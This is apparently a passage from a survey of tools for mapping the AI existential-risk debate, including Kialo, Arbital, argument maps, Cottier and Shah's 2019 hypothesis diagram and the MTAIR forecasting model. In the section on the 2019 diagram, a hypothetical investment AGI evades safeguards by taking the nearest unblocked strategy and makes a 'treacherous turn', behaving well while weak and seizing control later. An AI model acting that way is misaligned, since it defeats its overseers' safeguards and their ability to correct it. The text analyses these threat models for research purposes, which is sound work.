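Kialo's format does not suit the case for AI risk well. The three premises in the numbered list at the start support the conclusion only together. A user could post them as separate pros, but each gives little support by itself. A voter might reasonably say that "people will build AI far more capable than themselves" has almost no impact on "AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe", since capable AI could be harmless. The user could instead combine all three premises in a single claim, but then objections to different premises would appear in the same column. Kialo also has no separate category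 for an undercut, so it would appear as a con beside objections that deny a premise or the conclusion.

A refuted claim also keeps its position. If someone adds a false pro directly under the thesis and someone else refutes it one level down, a reader who looks only at the top level still sees the pro. Its impact score may fall, but people can vote on a claim without reading its replies.

Pitsos hoped that people would consult Kialo as they consult Wikipedia, and said that in a debate with over 2,000 unique arguments it would be hard to think of one that was missing. Few debates come near that size. *AI in the Gray* collected about 2,900 popular debates and found a median of 52 arguments and a mean of 131, which was raised by a small number of very large debates. In July 2023, Kialo reported over 720,000 claims in over 18,000 public debates, or about 40 claims per debate.

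*Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* draws on 47,219 claims about 741 topics but sorts only 7,386 of them by impact, probably because the rest had too few votes. Of the claims it sorts, 58% counted as impactful and 22% as not impactful. Voters seem to be generous, or else they mostly vote on claims they find impressive. Either way, a high score is not strong evidence that an argument is good.

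All these figures describe Kialo as a whole, so they do not show how large its discussions of AI risk are, how many people contributed to them, or how good the replies are.

The claims in *Artificial intelligence poses an existential risk to humanity*, a tree published elsewhere, vary considerably in quality. One objection is that systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already reason and plan better than people, although only in specific domains. That qualification greatly weakens the objection, because a sceptic can accept that a program is superhuman at one game. Another entry claims that AI could pose an existential threat by matching the best people at AI research alone, since many copies could then work on improving it. This claim is more useful, because it reduces what a believer in AI risk has to show.

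### Arbital

Arbital began as a site for explanations rather than arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed it to a programmer in the summer of 2014. The programmer found "a huge graveyard" of similar projects and turned him down, but later changed his mind, and the two began work in January 2015.

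They planned to solve five problems, roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings of pages, and ratings of users. The explanations would be better than Wikipedia's because the software would track which ideas each page required and which it taught, so it could put together a reading sequence for a particular person. They mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site full of AI safety pages, mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be generally accepted. So in 2016 the team, now four people, concentrated on mathematics.

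Readers liked the idea, and about nine investors put in $300,000, but few people wanted to write. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular contributors and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers came through a link from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

Late in 2016 the Arbital team skipped ahead to debate. LessWrong had declined by then, and alexei and Eric B (2016) proposed Arbital as the place where its scattered community could talk, in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each contained one proposition. Users could vote on a claim by giving a probability or marking how far they agreed. Bloggers could put the same claim into different posts, and readers could see where opinion divided.

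Giving probabilities to claims let readers see where they disagreed, which neither Horn's maps nor Kialo's impact votes can do. For example, one reader might give "some of those systems will pursue goals that conflict with human goals" a probability of 0.9 and another might give it 0.1. The reasons were still in the blog posts, though, so readers had to search those to find out why they disagreed.

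Separating a claim from its argument also makes voters' probabilities harder to interpret. In the made-up example from the first section, conflicting goals had a probability of 0.3 *given* far more capable AI, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 without that condition. If the claim doesn't state the condition, two voters who agree completely might enter different numbers, one 0.3 and the other 0.24.

The team split early in 2017. Two members wanted to keep working on debate, but the programmer no longer thought it would work, because almost everyone he talked to wanted better online discussions and almost nobody would put in the effort. He decided that people who said they would love a debate platform were imagining that others would write the content, and he admitted that he was no different. He spent the rest of the year building a blogging site for mathematicians, burned out, and closed the company.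 MIRI was to receive the software.

Arbital is weaker evidence about public debate than its ending suggests. The team approached only a few people about the debate features, and would-be contributors complained that they still needed an invitation. The team also never built some parts of Yudkowsky's design. It did test fairly well whether volunteers would write careful explanations of mathematics for strangers, and very few would.

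Arbital's public pages survive on LessWrong, though the company is gone. The old site had gradually decayed until nobody could log in, and in February 2025 the LessWrong team moved the pages over with MIRI's help. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* estimates that Yudkowsky wrote roughly 250,000 words of them, mostly on topics related to alignment. The team also brought back claims, which closely resembled an earlier LessWrong prediction feature, and "lenses", which are alternative pages on the same subject. It kept prerequisites and reading paths only on the imported pages, where users cannot change them.

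According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, most of these pages never had the readership they deserved, perhaps because Arbital did not take off. The LessWrong team therefore picked about twenty, after paying test readers to review the choice, and put them in a fixed order, although Arbital was originally meant to build a different path for each reader.

### Maps by individuals and small groups

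People working alone or in small groups could use stricter rules than a public platform because they did not have to teach the rules to thousands of users. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* is an exercise in the Argument Interchange Format, a standard for storing arguments so that different programs can read them. The format gives every inference its own node, so an objection to the inference itself, called an undercut, can be linked directly to that node.

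The exercise uses this for an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises. The singularity claim holds that AI will improve until it is far more intelligent than people. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon reply that the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Both premises could then be true without supporting the conclusion:

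```
Singularity claim ------+
                        |
                        +--> [INFERENCE] --> AI is an existential risk
                        |         ^
Orthogonality thesis ---+         |
                                  |  attacks
                                  |
                     Müller and Cannon: the two premises
                     use "intelligence" in different senses
```

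The diagram makes clear what the next reply needs to address, though a prose survey could explain the rest just as well. Evidence that AI is improving quickly would not answer the objection, because it supports a premise that the objection does not dispute. A defender could argue that the orthogonality thesis also holds for general intelligence, a reply the exercise mentions but does not pursue.

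Bostrom's original argument differs from the reconstruction in the map, since it relies on a "singleton" (a single agent powerful enough to suppress all competitors) and on the instrumental convergence thesis. The map's author judged the two versions to be essentially the same and gave their inferences one shared identifier, so an attack on the reconstruction automatically counts against Bostrom's original. Anyone who thinks that Müller and Cannon attacked a weaker argument than Bostrom's would have to give the inferences separate identifiers.

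Because the format is strict, software can work out which arguments withstand attack. It looks for sets of arguments that a person could accept together and that together counter every attack on the set. The exercise applies this method to the philosopher David Chalmers's premise that AI somewhat more intelligent than people will lead to AI that is vastly more intelligent. Chalmers called possible obstacles "defeaters", which include a lack of motivation to build better AI, diminishing returns, deliberate prevention and a shortage of resources.

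| Stage | What the map contains | What the software finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The premise and the defeaters attack each other. | Two acceptable sets, one with the premise and one with the defeaters |
| 2 | Chalmers answers every defeater. Against diminishing returns he uses the "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. | One set, with the premise |
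| 3 | A critic attacks the proportionality thesis with the "complexity brake", the idea that progress on intelligence gets harder the further it goes. | One set, without the premise |
| 4 | Chalmers replies that the complexity brake is only another diminishing-returns argument, which the proportionality thesis already defeats. | Two sets again |

The replies at stages 2 and 3 answer the arguments before them. If more intelligence brings a matching gain in design ability, returns do not diminish, and if each advance is harder than the last, the gain may not be enough. The reply at stage 4 is weaker because it classifies the complexity brake as a diminishing-returns argument without giving a reason to think it false. By then each side is denying what the other asserts, and only evidence about how hard the research becomes could settle the disagreement. The exercise ends at this deadlock, with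 a note that Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis in more detail.

The software's verdict reverses completely at stage 3 because one surviving defeater is enough to reject the premise. It cannot express that the complexity brake might only slow the rise to superintelligence. This matters because a slower rise would give several projects time to get there, making a singleton less likely. The exercise's author found it hard to analyse claims about future events whose plausibility depends on their order and timing.

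AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* tries to give an answer, which Horn's readers had asked for. It is the top page of a nested set. It groups arguments by scenario, such as AI agents with bad goals taking control or AI giving power to malicious people, and links to longer pages on some of the arguments. Three of the arguments have a summary and an "apparent status", which is AI Impacts' verdict.

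One of the three is that people dominate other species through superior intelligence, so a more intelligent "species" of AI would dominate people. AI Impacts calls this somewhat suggestive but apparently invalid, because among animals more intelligence does not generally bring more dominance. It gives a similar verdict on the argument that people will lose control to faster and more competent AI, remarking that owning software far superior to themselves does not generally seem to disempower people. That comparison works for a chess program or a spreadsheet, but it is much less reassuring about systems that pursue their own goals, the kind that worry most proponents.

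The verdicts help readers see that some boxes are stronger than others, and each comes with a reason that critics can dispute. However, they are one group's opinion, and most of the other scenarios have no verdict. The page was last edited in July 2024 and carries a notice that it may be incoherent or inaccurate. AI Impacts concludes that the evidence appears to suggest a substantial risk, though it knows of no conclusive argument.

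AI Impacts also polled readers on its ten short arguments, but the wording was ambiguous. One reader commented that the post did not distinguish between an existential risk being possible and being likely. This reader had answered whether the risk was likely, and often said no. Two people who both thought the risk was 5% might therefore give opposite answers, if one was judging whether it was possible and the other whether it was likely.

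After AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, one author wrote a scheme to combine many people's verdicts. It rests on four hypotheses about artificial superintelligence that are supposed to imply an existential risk if all are true. The first is that people will create such a system within twenty years. The author collected online sources, extracted individual arguments and sorted them into two trees, one with evidence for the hypotheses and one with evidence against them. Under the first hypothesis, for example, the opposing tree has branches for "superintelligence is impossible" and "superintelligence is very far away". Contributors would assess each argument and then write a synthesis at every branching point, working upwards until each hypothesis had a rating such as "likely".

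A reader could stop at the rating or go down a branch to see where it came from, which is difficult to do with an essay. But sorting arguments by type and side separates them from their replies. A reply to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, for example, belongs in the supporting tree, away from the claim itself. The ratings also make it easy to miss how uncertainty compounds. If four hypotheses are each "likely", with a 0.7 chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only about 0.24.

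The author wanted the scheme to be unbiased but acknowledged that the sample entries reflected a personal view. In the same text, the author wrote that the overwhelming majority of opponents use fallacies or dodge the question, which was unlikely to encourage them to contribute. Their help was essential because the plan relied on people from all sides correcting one another on a shared website. The author wrote a specification for that website but did not build it.

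## The 2019 diagram of hypotheses in AI alignment

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted a diagram that two people could finish because it covered far less than the volunteer maps. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) left out most of the reasons for and against each idea and showed only the hypotheses that they considered both important and controversial. They were looking for cruxes, and they thought that other writers had recently clarified individual arguments for AI risk but that few had explained why someone would favour one argument over another.

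The hypotheses appear as questions. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from a question to the hypothesis, scenario for how AI turns out, or research approach which that answer favours. "Defer" means putting off an answer until the question is clearer. The arrows stand for evidence or loose relations, so a "yes" makes the next box more plausible without proving it. Some arrows have a short reason written beside them, and readers who disagree with a reason are warned not to follow its arrow blindly.

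Like an argument map, the diagram has no numbers, but unlike one, it has no root claim. Its paths end in several scenarios and research approaches, so readers can use it to see what a belief implies, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### The fifteen hypotheses

Many of the questions mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Cottier and Shah define as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. An AGI need not be an agent with goals of its own, and seven of the fifteen hypotheses concern whether it will be one:

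- *Agentive AGI?* Is the first AGI best understood as a single agent that pursues its goals without limit?
- *Incentive for agentive AGI?* Would such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other superintelligent systems?
- *Modularity over integration?* With the same resources, would a collection of separate AI systems outperform a single integrated one?
- *Current AI R&D extrapolates to AI services?* The AI systems of 2019 generally lacked broad abilities and long-term goals. Will that still be true once AI automates AI research and people have a wide range of superintelligent services?
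- *Incidental agentive AGI?* Might agents emerge by accident from something that people or other AI systems build?
- *Convergent rationality?* Will any sufficiently capable AI come to act as a rational agent that chooses actions for their consequences?
- *Mesa-optimisation?* Will a process that searches for good solutions produce a system that is itself a powerful optimiser, perhaps with a different objective? Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people, who often pursue pleasure even when it leaves them with fewer children.

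The main alternative to an agent is the engineer Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do particular tasks and together cover everything an AGI could do. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler complains that studies of superintelligence usually picture a rational agent, an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Cottier and Shah note that people in an economy specialise, which suggests that separate services work well, although people may specialise only because their brains are small. They also give evidence against separate services: engineers had recently had success with training a system as a whole instead of designing its parts separately.

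Three more hypotheses concern the speed of progress:

- *Discontinuity to AGI?* Will AI capabilities grow explosively just before the first agentive AGI, for instance after a new algorithm or a large increase in computing power?
- *Discontinuity from AGI?* Will they grow explosively afterwards?
- *Recursive self improvement?* Is an AI that improves itself through its own research more likely than automated research spread across many systems?

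Early arguments for AI risk relied on a jump in capabilities, which would leave people less time to correct mistakes. Cottier and Shah say that support for this idea had apparently fallen a lot, partly because of writing by Grace and by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but they could not tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the debate. Earlier authors had rarely separated a jump *to* AGI from a jump *from* AGI. The difference matters for planning because people could have studied slightly weaker systems for years before a jump from AGI, but would have had little practice with them before a jump to AGI.

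Two hypotheses ask what researchers still need to learn:

- *ML scales to AGI?* Can contemporary machine learning (ML) reach human-level ability without fundamental changes in its methods?
- *Deep insights needed?* Does building an aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence?

Another, *Broad basin for corrigibility?*, concerns AI that is corrigible, which here means that it tries to help its overseer, keeps improving its understanding of what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any systems it builds are aligned too. The question is whether such an AI would correct small errors in its own alignment, as a ball pushed slightly up the side of a bowl rolls back down. If so, only a large error would put it beyond self-correction.

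The last two describe ways for things to go wrong:

- *Inconspicuous failure?* Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate?
- *Creeping failure?* Could small problems accumulate into a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence? People would have time to notice these problems, but the economic benefits of each new use of AI might outweigh them until society depended on a system that nobody could safely remove.

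### From agents to near-proof assurance

One path through the diagram leads to the most demanding research aim on it, near proof-level assurance of alignment. This means confidence close to that of a mathematical proof, obtained before anyone runs the system. The following sketch simplifies the path and leaves out most of the boxes around it:

```
Incentive for agentive AGI? --+
                              +--> AGENTIVE AGI?
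Incidental agentive AGI? -----+      |
                                     |-- no ----> Comprehensive AI
                                     |            services
                                     |-- defer -> (first clarify what
                                     |            an agent is)
                                     | yes
                                     v
                              INCONSPICUOUS FAILURE?
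                                     |
                                     |-- no ----> Use feedback loops to
                                     |            correct course as we go
                                     | yes
                                     v
                              (NEAR) PROOF-LEVEL ASSURANCE
                              OF ALIGNMENT
```

If a company builds an AGI to manage its investments, and the system turns out to be an agent whose overriding goal is to increase the fund's value, then the answer to "Agentive AGI?" is yes.

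Cottier and Shah give three reasons why the company might then fail to see a disaster coming. The system could get around each safeguard with the closest strategy the safeguard does not block. If the company forbids it to bribe officials, for example, it might hire their relatives. It could also behave well while it is weak and seize control once nobody can stop it, which writers on AI risk call a treacherous turn. Or it could encounter conditions unlike those in its training, such as markets its own trades have transformed, and act in ways that no test revealed.

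If any of this is right, passing a thousand tests is weak evidence that the system is safe, and the company may not survive its first mistake. Trial and error is then a bad plan, so a "yes" to "Inconspicuous failure?" favours assurance close to proof. Cottier and Shah associate this reasoning most closely with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

Someone who follows Drexler answers "no" to the first question. The company could buy one service that forecasts prices, another that drafts trades and a third that checks them, with no single system pursuing the fund's growth. It might prefer this arrangement even if an agent were more efficient, because the agent would be too risky or too difficult to build. But a lack of incentive to build agents is not enough to justify the "no", because agents might still emerge by accident. The sceptic also needs some reason to doubt convergent rationality and mesa-optimisation.

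Another sceptic accepts that the system will be an agent but rejects the hypothesis labelled "Inconspicuous failure?". If progress is gradual, a weaker version of the investment system would probably try to evade its safeguards first, and clumsily enough for someone to notice. The company could then fix the problem before building a stronger version. A broad basin of corrigibility would also help, because small errors would tend to shrink. This sceptic's position therefore depends on answers elsewhere in the diagram, above all that there will be no discontinuity. Someone who expects a treacherous turn will reply that the weaker version might be just clever enough to wait before trying to evade its safeguards.

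The last arrow is also open to doubt. Even if failures are nearly impossible to foresee, that does not mean anyone can prove a system safe. Someone who answers "yes" twice could conclude that people should not build such agents at all.

### Which disagreements affect the choice of research

The path shows how two researchers who both want safe AI can each think that the other is wasting time. Cottier and Shah call "Agentive AGI?" a strong crux between those who want near-proof assurance and those who deny that alignment is a problem where a single false move is fatal. Several other hypotheses also bear directly on what a researcher should work on:

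| Hypothesis | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Inconspicuous failure? | Near-proof assurance | Correcting course through feedback |
| Discontinuity to or from AGI? | Getting alignment right in advance | Learning by trial and error |
| ML scales to AGI? | Safety research on current machine learning | Foundational research on intelligence and agency |
| Broad basin for corrigibility? | Building AI that helps its overseers correct it | Near-proof assurance |

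The links are loose, so people who agree on one row may still disagree about what to do. Two people may both expect machine learning to scale, yet one may choose foundational research because they think alignment needs deep insights anyway. Work on current systems can also make sense to someone who doubts that machine learning will scale. Its proponents admit that a change of methods could make much of it irrelevant, but they think the chance that it will matter justifies doing it. Cottier and Shah add that research can itself change the answer, since each workable plan for building safe AGI from current techniques is some evidence that those techniques will scale.

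The diagram also showed how much of the debate depended on poorly defined terms. Its most influential question is whether AGI will be "goal-directed". "Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment", which presents the diagram, acknowledges that this term had no formal definition and describes it as behaviour that carries over to new circumstances and acquires power and resources. Anyone who calls an AGI goal-directed in this sense has already granted that it will gather power. Thorstad thinks defenders of instrumental convergence have failed to show this, so his objection has no natural place in the diagram.

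*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (Shah, 2020) summarises an argument with a similar weakness. Its first premise is that nobody will be able to steal a powerful AI's resources. A system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources through a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Theorems about such bets seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The final step is that anything that maximises expected utility is goal-directed, and therefore dangerous.

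The argument's weak step is from maximising a utility function to being goal-directed. A machine that only blinks a light maximises a utility function that values blinking most, yet nobody would expect it to take over the world. "Goal-directed" must therefore mean something narrower than "maximises some utility function", and until someone defines it, a reader cannot tell whether the argument works. This makes "Defer" a reasonable answer to "Agentive AGI?", but neither an argument map nor an influence diagram has an obvious way to record that answer.

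### What the diagram left out

Cottier and Shah deliberately omitted premises that seemed uncontroversial among people who worked on AI safety. These included the orthogonality thesis; the complexity of human values, which makes them hard to write down; and "Goodhart's Curse", the tendency of a powerful optimiser to find cases where a measure no longer matches what it stands for. They also took for granted that people would deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic.

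This kept the diagram small, but it suited people who already accepted much of the case for AI risk. An outside critic could fail to find the premise they reject. The diagram has no place for Müller and Cannon's objection about the two senses of "intelligence", or for Grace's suggestion that a system could learn human values accurately enough, which bears on the complexity of values and on Goodhart's Curse.

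One commenter pointed out that the diagram covers accidents with AI and omits its misuse. A system that does exactly what its owner intends is aligned in the diagram's sense, but its owner could still use it to carry out a massacre. The diagram also has no box for AI that increases other risks, such as nuclear war. Cottier replied that this was partly a matter of personal interest and that there was perhaps too little writing on those dangers to map, though he admitted he had not read all of it.

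The same commenter proposed adding a crux, whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah himself had argued elsewhere that they probably would, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Others expect developers to fix only the visible symptoms of a problem and carry on, or note that a company bears only a small part of the harm from extinction. The question matters to the path above because feedback can correct mistakes only if somebody acts on it. Cottier agreed that this was a crux. The diagram also omits when AGI might arrive, although someone who expects it soon may decide that foundational research will take too long.

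The diagram leaves out some arrows to stay readable. A reader asked why an arrow ran from agentive AGI to a box about AI outcompeting people economically, and suggested that it should lead to "target loading fails", roughly a failure to give an AI the goals its designers intended. Cottier answered that the link to target loading might make sense but was not strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow can therefore mean either that the authors saw no connection or that they judged it too weak to draw.

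Cottier also could not be certain why the existing arrow was there. He had not written the reason down in detail, so he worked out a plausible one: AI systems that outcompete people are in some sense working against them, and having goals makes this worse. An argument map would have shown the reason in its own box. In this diagram, other readers had little chance of checking the reason, since even one of the two authors had to reconstruct it after a few months.

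In October 2021 another reader found more gaps. For example, the diagram has no arrow from comprehensive AI services to correcting course through feedback, though one would expect it because these services would give people better tools. The reader had begun to rebuild the diagram in software for computing with beliefs, intending to add probabilities, but stopped because it seemed wrong to rework someone else's diagram without talking to them first. The original was made in Google Drawings, which can draw arrows but cannot check or calculate anything.

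### Two hypotheses in 2026

That reader also asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's plans and whether a newer version existed. The closest thing to a revision is the larger model in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which builds on the diagram. Some evidence about the diagram's original questions has also emerged since it was published.

Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. This supports a "yes" to "Incentive for agentive AGI?", since customers evidently find it useful to hand over a whole task. But most of these products take a goal from a user and stop when they finish, so Drexler could fairly call them services. The hypothesis concerns single agents with a worthwhile advantage over other *superintelligent* systems, and demand for today's products is weaker evidence of that.

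AI developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. This makes automated AI research look much less speculative than it did in 2019, but it does not settle the question "Recursive self improvement?", which contrasts an AI that improves itself with automation spread across many systems. A company whose models write most of the code for their successors, while its staff choose the projects and judge the results, fits both descriptions. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the answer, and a more informative measure would be how much progress slows when people have to make the decisions.

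## The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project

Ben Cottier, who drew the 2019 diagram with Rohin Shah, later joined a larger team that wanted a map that could calculate probabilities. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". The laboratory funded it for one year, and members from outside the laboratory volunteered until most of them received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project. In July 2021 the team began a series of eight posts about the model, and in June 2022 the three leaders published the report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* with Cottier, Sam Clarke, Sammy Martin and Issa Rice.

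The team planned first to map the main hypotheses and cruxes in the debate, using published writing and advice from outside researchers. It would then add probabilities through elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts. Users could replace these estimates with their own. A finished model might estimate the chance that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular line of research prevents it. A funder could also see how the value of that research would change if hardware improved faster than expected. When the posts appeared, the map was well advanced, but the elicitation was still mostly a plan.

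The model's central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically relevant mental work at least as well as people, or can quickly learn to. HLMI may be many systems that share this work, so Drexler's collection of specialised services could count. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" because some people think the term assumes too much about the nature of intelligence.

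### The six main parts

The model is an influence diagram divided into modules, which are smaller diagrams that pass their results to one another.

| Module | Question | Main inputs | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies and priors | How hard is it to make an intelligent system more intelligent? | Evolution, the brain, human culture, machine learning, the history of AI, general views about intelligence | How hard improvements are at and beyond HLMI, and what might limit them |
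| Paths to HLMI | When will HLMI arrive, and what kind will it be? | The analogies module, computing power, the needs of each method | A date and a type of HLMI |
| Takeoff | What happens to AI and the economy once HLMI arrives? | The two modules above, spare hardware | The speed of growth and how many projects have powerful AI |
| Learned optimisation | Will training produce a system with the wrong objective? | The type of HLMI, the training task, safety research | The chance that people cannot correct the system |
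| Safety research | Can research make HLMI safe in advance or correctable later? | Research agendas, answers from the other modules | Changes in the chance of each failure |
| Failure modes | How could HLMI lead to catastrophe? | Alignment, correction and takeoff | The chance of a takeover or a gradual loss of control |

An arrow means that learning about one node should change a person's estimate of the next, but the first need not cause the second. For example, one arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs researchers still need. The breakthroughs affect the date, but someone who learned that HLMI was only two years away would have good reason to think that few breakthroughs remained.

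The arrows cannot form a loop, so the model omits some plausible effects. For example, AI might speed up economic growth before HLMI arrives, and the extra wealth might pay for more AI research.

### From brains and evolution to a date

The analogies module grew out of debates such as the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano over human evolution. Yudkowsky has argued that evolution produced huge gains in human intelligence without a matching increase in selection for it, and that AI might therefore improve suddenly. Christiano doubts that evolution is an example of this and expects smoother progress. The team concluded that each relied on an unstated belief about how hard it is to improve a system that is already about as intelligent as a person. They made this belief an output of the module and reported that it was the most important difference between many accounts of AI takeoff, the transition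 from HLMI to superintelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from the brain. The human genome is small, which suggests that the brain's design is fairly simple. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may also use much the same circuitry throughout. When scientists rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part took on some visual functions. However, the neocortex's regions have different functions and lie in the same places in different people, which is evidence against uniform circuitry. If one simple design produces human intelligence, engineers may be more likely to find another that they can quickly scale up.

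The team separated the truth of such a claim from its relevance to AI, with a method known as a naive Bayes classifier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that improvements at HLMI are equally likely to be easy or hard. Suppose also that a uniform neocortex has a probability of 0.6 if they are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. Someone who knew that the neocortex was uniform would then calculate

P(easy | uniform) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

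If it is not uniform, the same calculation gives 0.4. A neuroscientist who is 80% confident that it is uniform should therefore arrive at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. She can supply the 80% without an opinion about AI. The 0.6 and 0.4 are harder to estimate because they concern how closely brains resemble future machines, which the team was much less certain about than the biology.

The method is "naive" because it assumes that pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether improvements are easy. A small genome and a uniform neocortex may both reflect the same simple design. If the genome has the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, adding it raises the result from 0.6 to about 0.69. But if the genome adds no information beyond the neocortex, the result should stay at 0.6.

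The result feeds into the module on paths to HLMI, which estimates how much computing power each method of building it would need. For deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, the team used five comparisons or "anchors". It took four of them, with small changes, from a report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

- *Human lifetime:* the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood. This is 86 billion neurons × the computing done by each neuron per year × 18 years, increased to allow for what evolution has already built into a newborn.
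- *Evolution:* the computing needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence.
- *Human genome:* the computing needed to train a system with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes.
- *Neural network:* the computing needed to train a network that does about as much computing as a brain when it runs.
- *Extrapolation:* the computing at which deep learning would reach human scores on standard tests if recent trends continued. This was the team's addition.

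The evolution anchor has several parts:

```
    computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons
  + computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings
  ---------------------------------------------------------------
    x  how lucky evolution was on Earth
    /  how much faster engineers could do it
```

The team estimated how much luck was involved by asking how many Earth-like planets produce something like an ancient jellyfish for each one that produces a technological species. If the answer is a thousand, and the difference is not due to something unusual about Earth's environment, the computing requirement could rise a thousandfold.

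One commenter suggested that other species on Earth might have been as intelligent as people but left no trace because they lacked hands, which would mean that evolution found intelligence more easily than it seems. The reply was that it would take at least ten such species, not closely related, to reduce the requirement by even a factor of ten, and that so many would be astonishing. An argument map could have shown that the suggestion supports an earlier date, but the formula also showed that it would probably make little difference.

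Evidence that the brain is simple affects the deep-learning estimate in more than one way:

```
Evidence that the brain's design is simple
 |
 |-- Improvements at HLMI are more likely to be easy.
 |     |-- Give more weight to anchors that need less computing.
 |     |-- Suitable training data is more likely to be within reach.
 |
 |-- Give more weight to the human lifetime anchor.
```

The module then compares the computing HLMI needs with the computing a project can afford, which is its budget divided by the price of computing. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project in 2021. It later grows with the world economy, unless companies race to build HLMI or a government pays for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would cost about 1% of the richest country's GDP. The price of computing falls at an uncertain rate until it reaches economic or physical limits.

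Suppose that a project can afford one unit of computing today and that this amount doubles every two years. If the lifetime anchor requires 1,000 units, deep learning will have enough after about 20 years. If the evolution anchor requires a million, it will take about 40. Someone who gives the first anchor a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1 could combine them in three ways:

- Averaging the amounts gives about 101,000 units, which takes 33 years.
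- Averaging their logarithms gives about 2,000 units, which takes 22 years.
- Treating the weights as probabilities gives a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of 40.

The team planned to use a weighted linear combination of the anchors, with a wide range of uncertainty around each. The anchors are so far apart that the scale used for averaging could affect the result as much as the evidence about the brain. The third approach also preserves the disagreement, while the other two replace it with an intermediate figure that neither side might believe.

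### Other routes to HLMI

Deep learning is one of seven routes in the model. The others are simulated evolution, a combination of statistical and symbolic methods, designs inspired by cognitive science, brain emulation, brain-like hardware or software that does not copy a whole brain, and methods not yet invented. Each route succeeds once both its hardware and software are ready. The model uses the date of whichever route succeeds first.

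Errors in the estimated dates can bias this calculation even if they are as likely to be early as late. Suppose two routes will both succeed in 2050, but each estimate is independently ten years too early or ten years too late, with equal probability. The earlier estimate will on average be 2045. Within a route, errors push the estimate later instead, because the model uses the later of the hardware and software dates. The team recognised both biases and did not know which was larger, so it left them uncorrected.

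The module also makes a second kind of estimate, which ignores how AI works and asks how long other ambitious scientific projects took. The team adapted this approach from the researcher Tom Davidson. Its example uses nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two of these succeeded in a combined 88 years of serious effort, a rate of about 2.3% per year. Because years of failure suggest that a project is hard, the chance then falls over time:

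P(HLMI this year) = 1 / (Y + m),

where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m depends on the starting rate. A starting rate of 2.3% gives m = 44. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, Y was 66 in 2022. The chance of HLMI that year was therefore 1/110, or about 0.9%. Continuing the formula gives a total chance of about 21% by the end of 2050.

The team also ran the calculation using the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions for comparison, which gives 0.3% for 2022 and about 8% by 2050. The choice of projects also matters, since adding nuclear fusion, with about seventy years of effort and no commercial power station, would lower the starting rate from 2.3% to about 1.3%. The team called its example dubious. Another version counts doublings of computing power instead of years, for people who think hardware drives AI progress.

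Finally, the module combines these estimates with a third, which extends current trends in automation and AI research. It can also lower the estimated chance of a very early date for people who think AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close.

### Takeoff

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post by Martin and Eth, describes what might follow. It separates an intelligence explosion from a sudden jump in capabilities that does not depend on AI improving itself. The post summarises the positions of Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic:

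| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capabilities jump around HLMI without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings first | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
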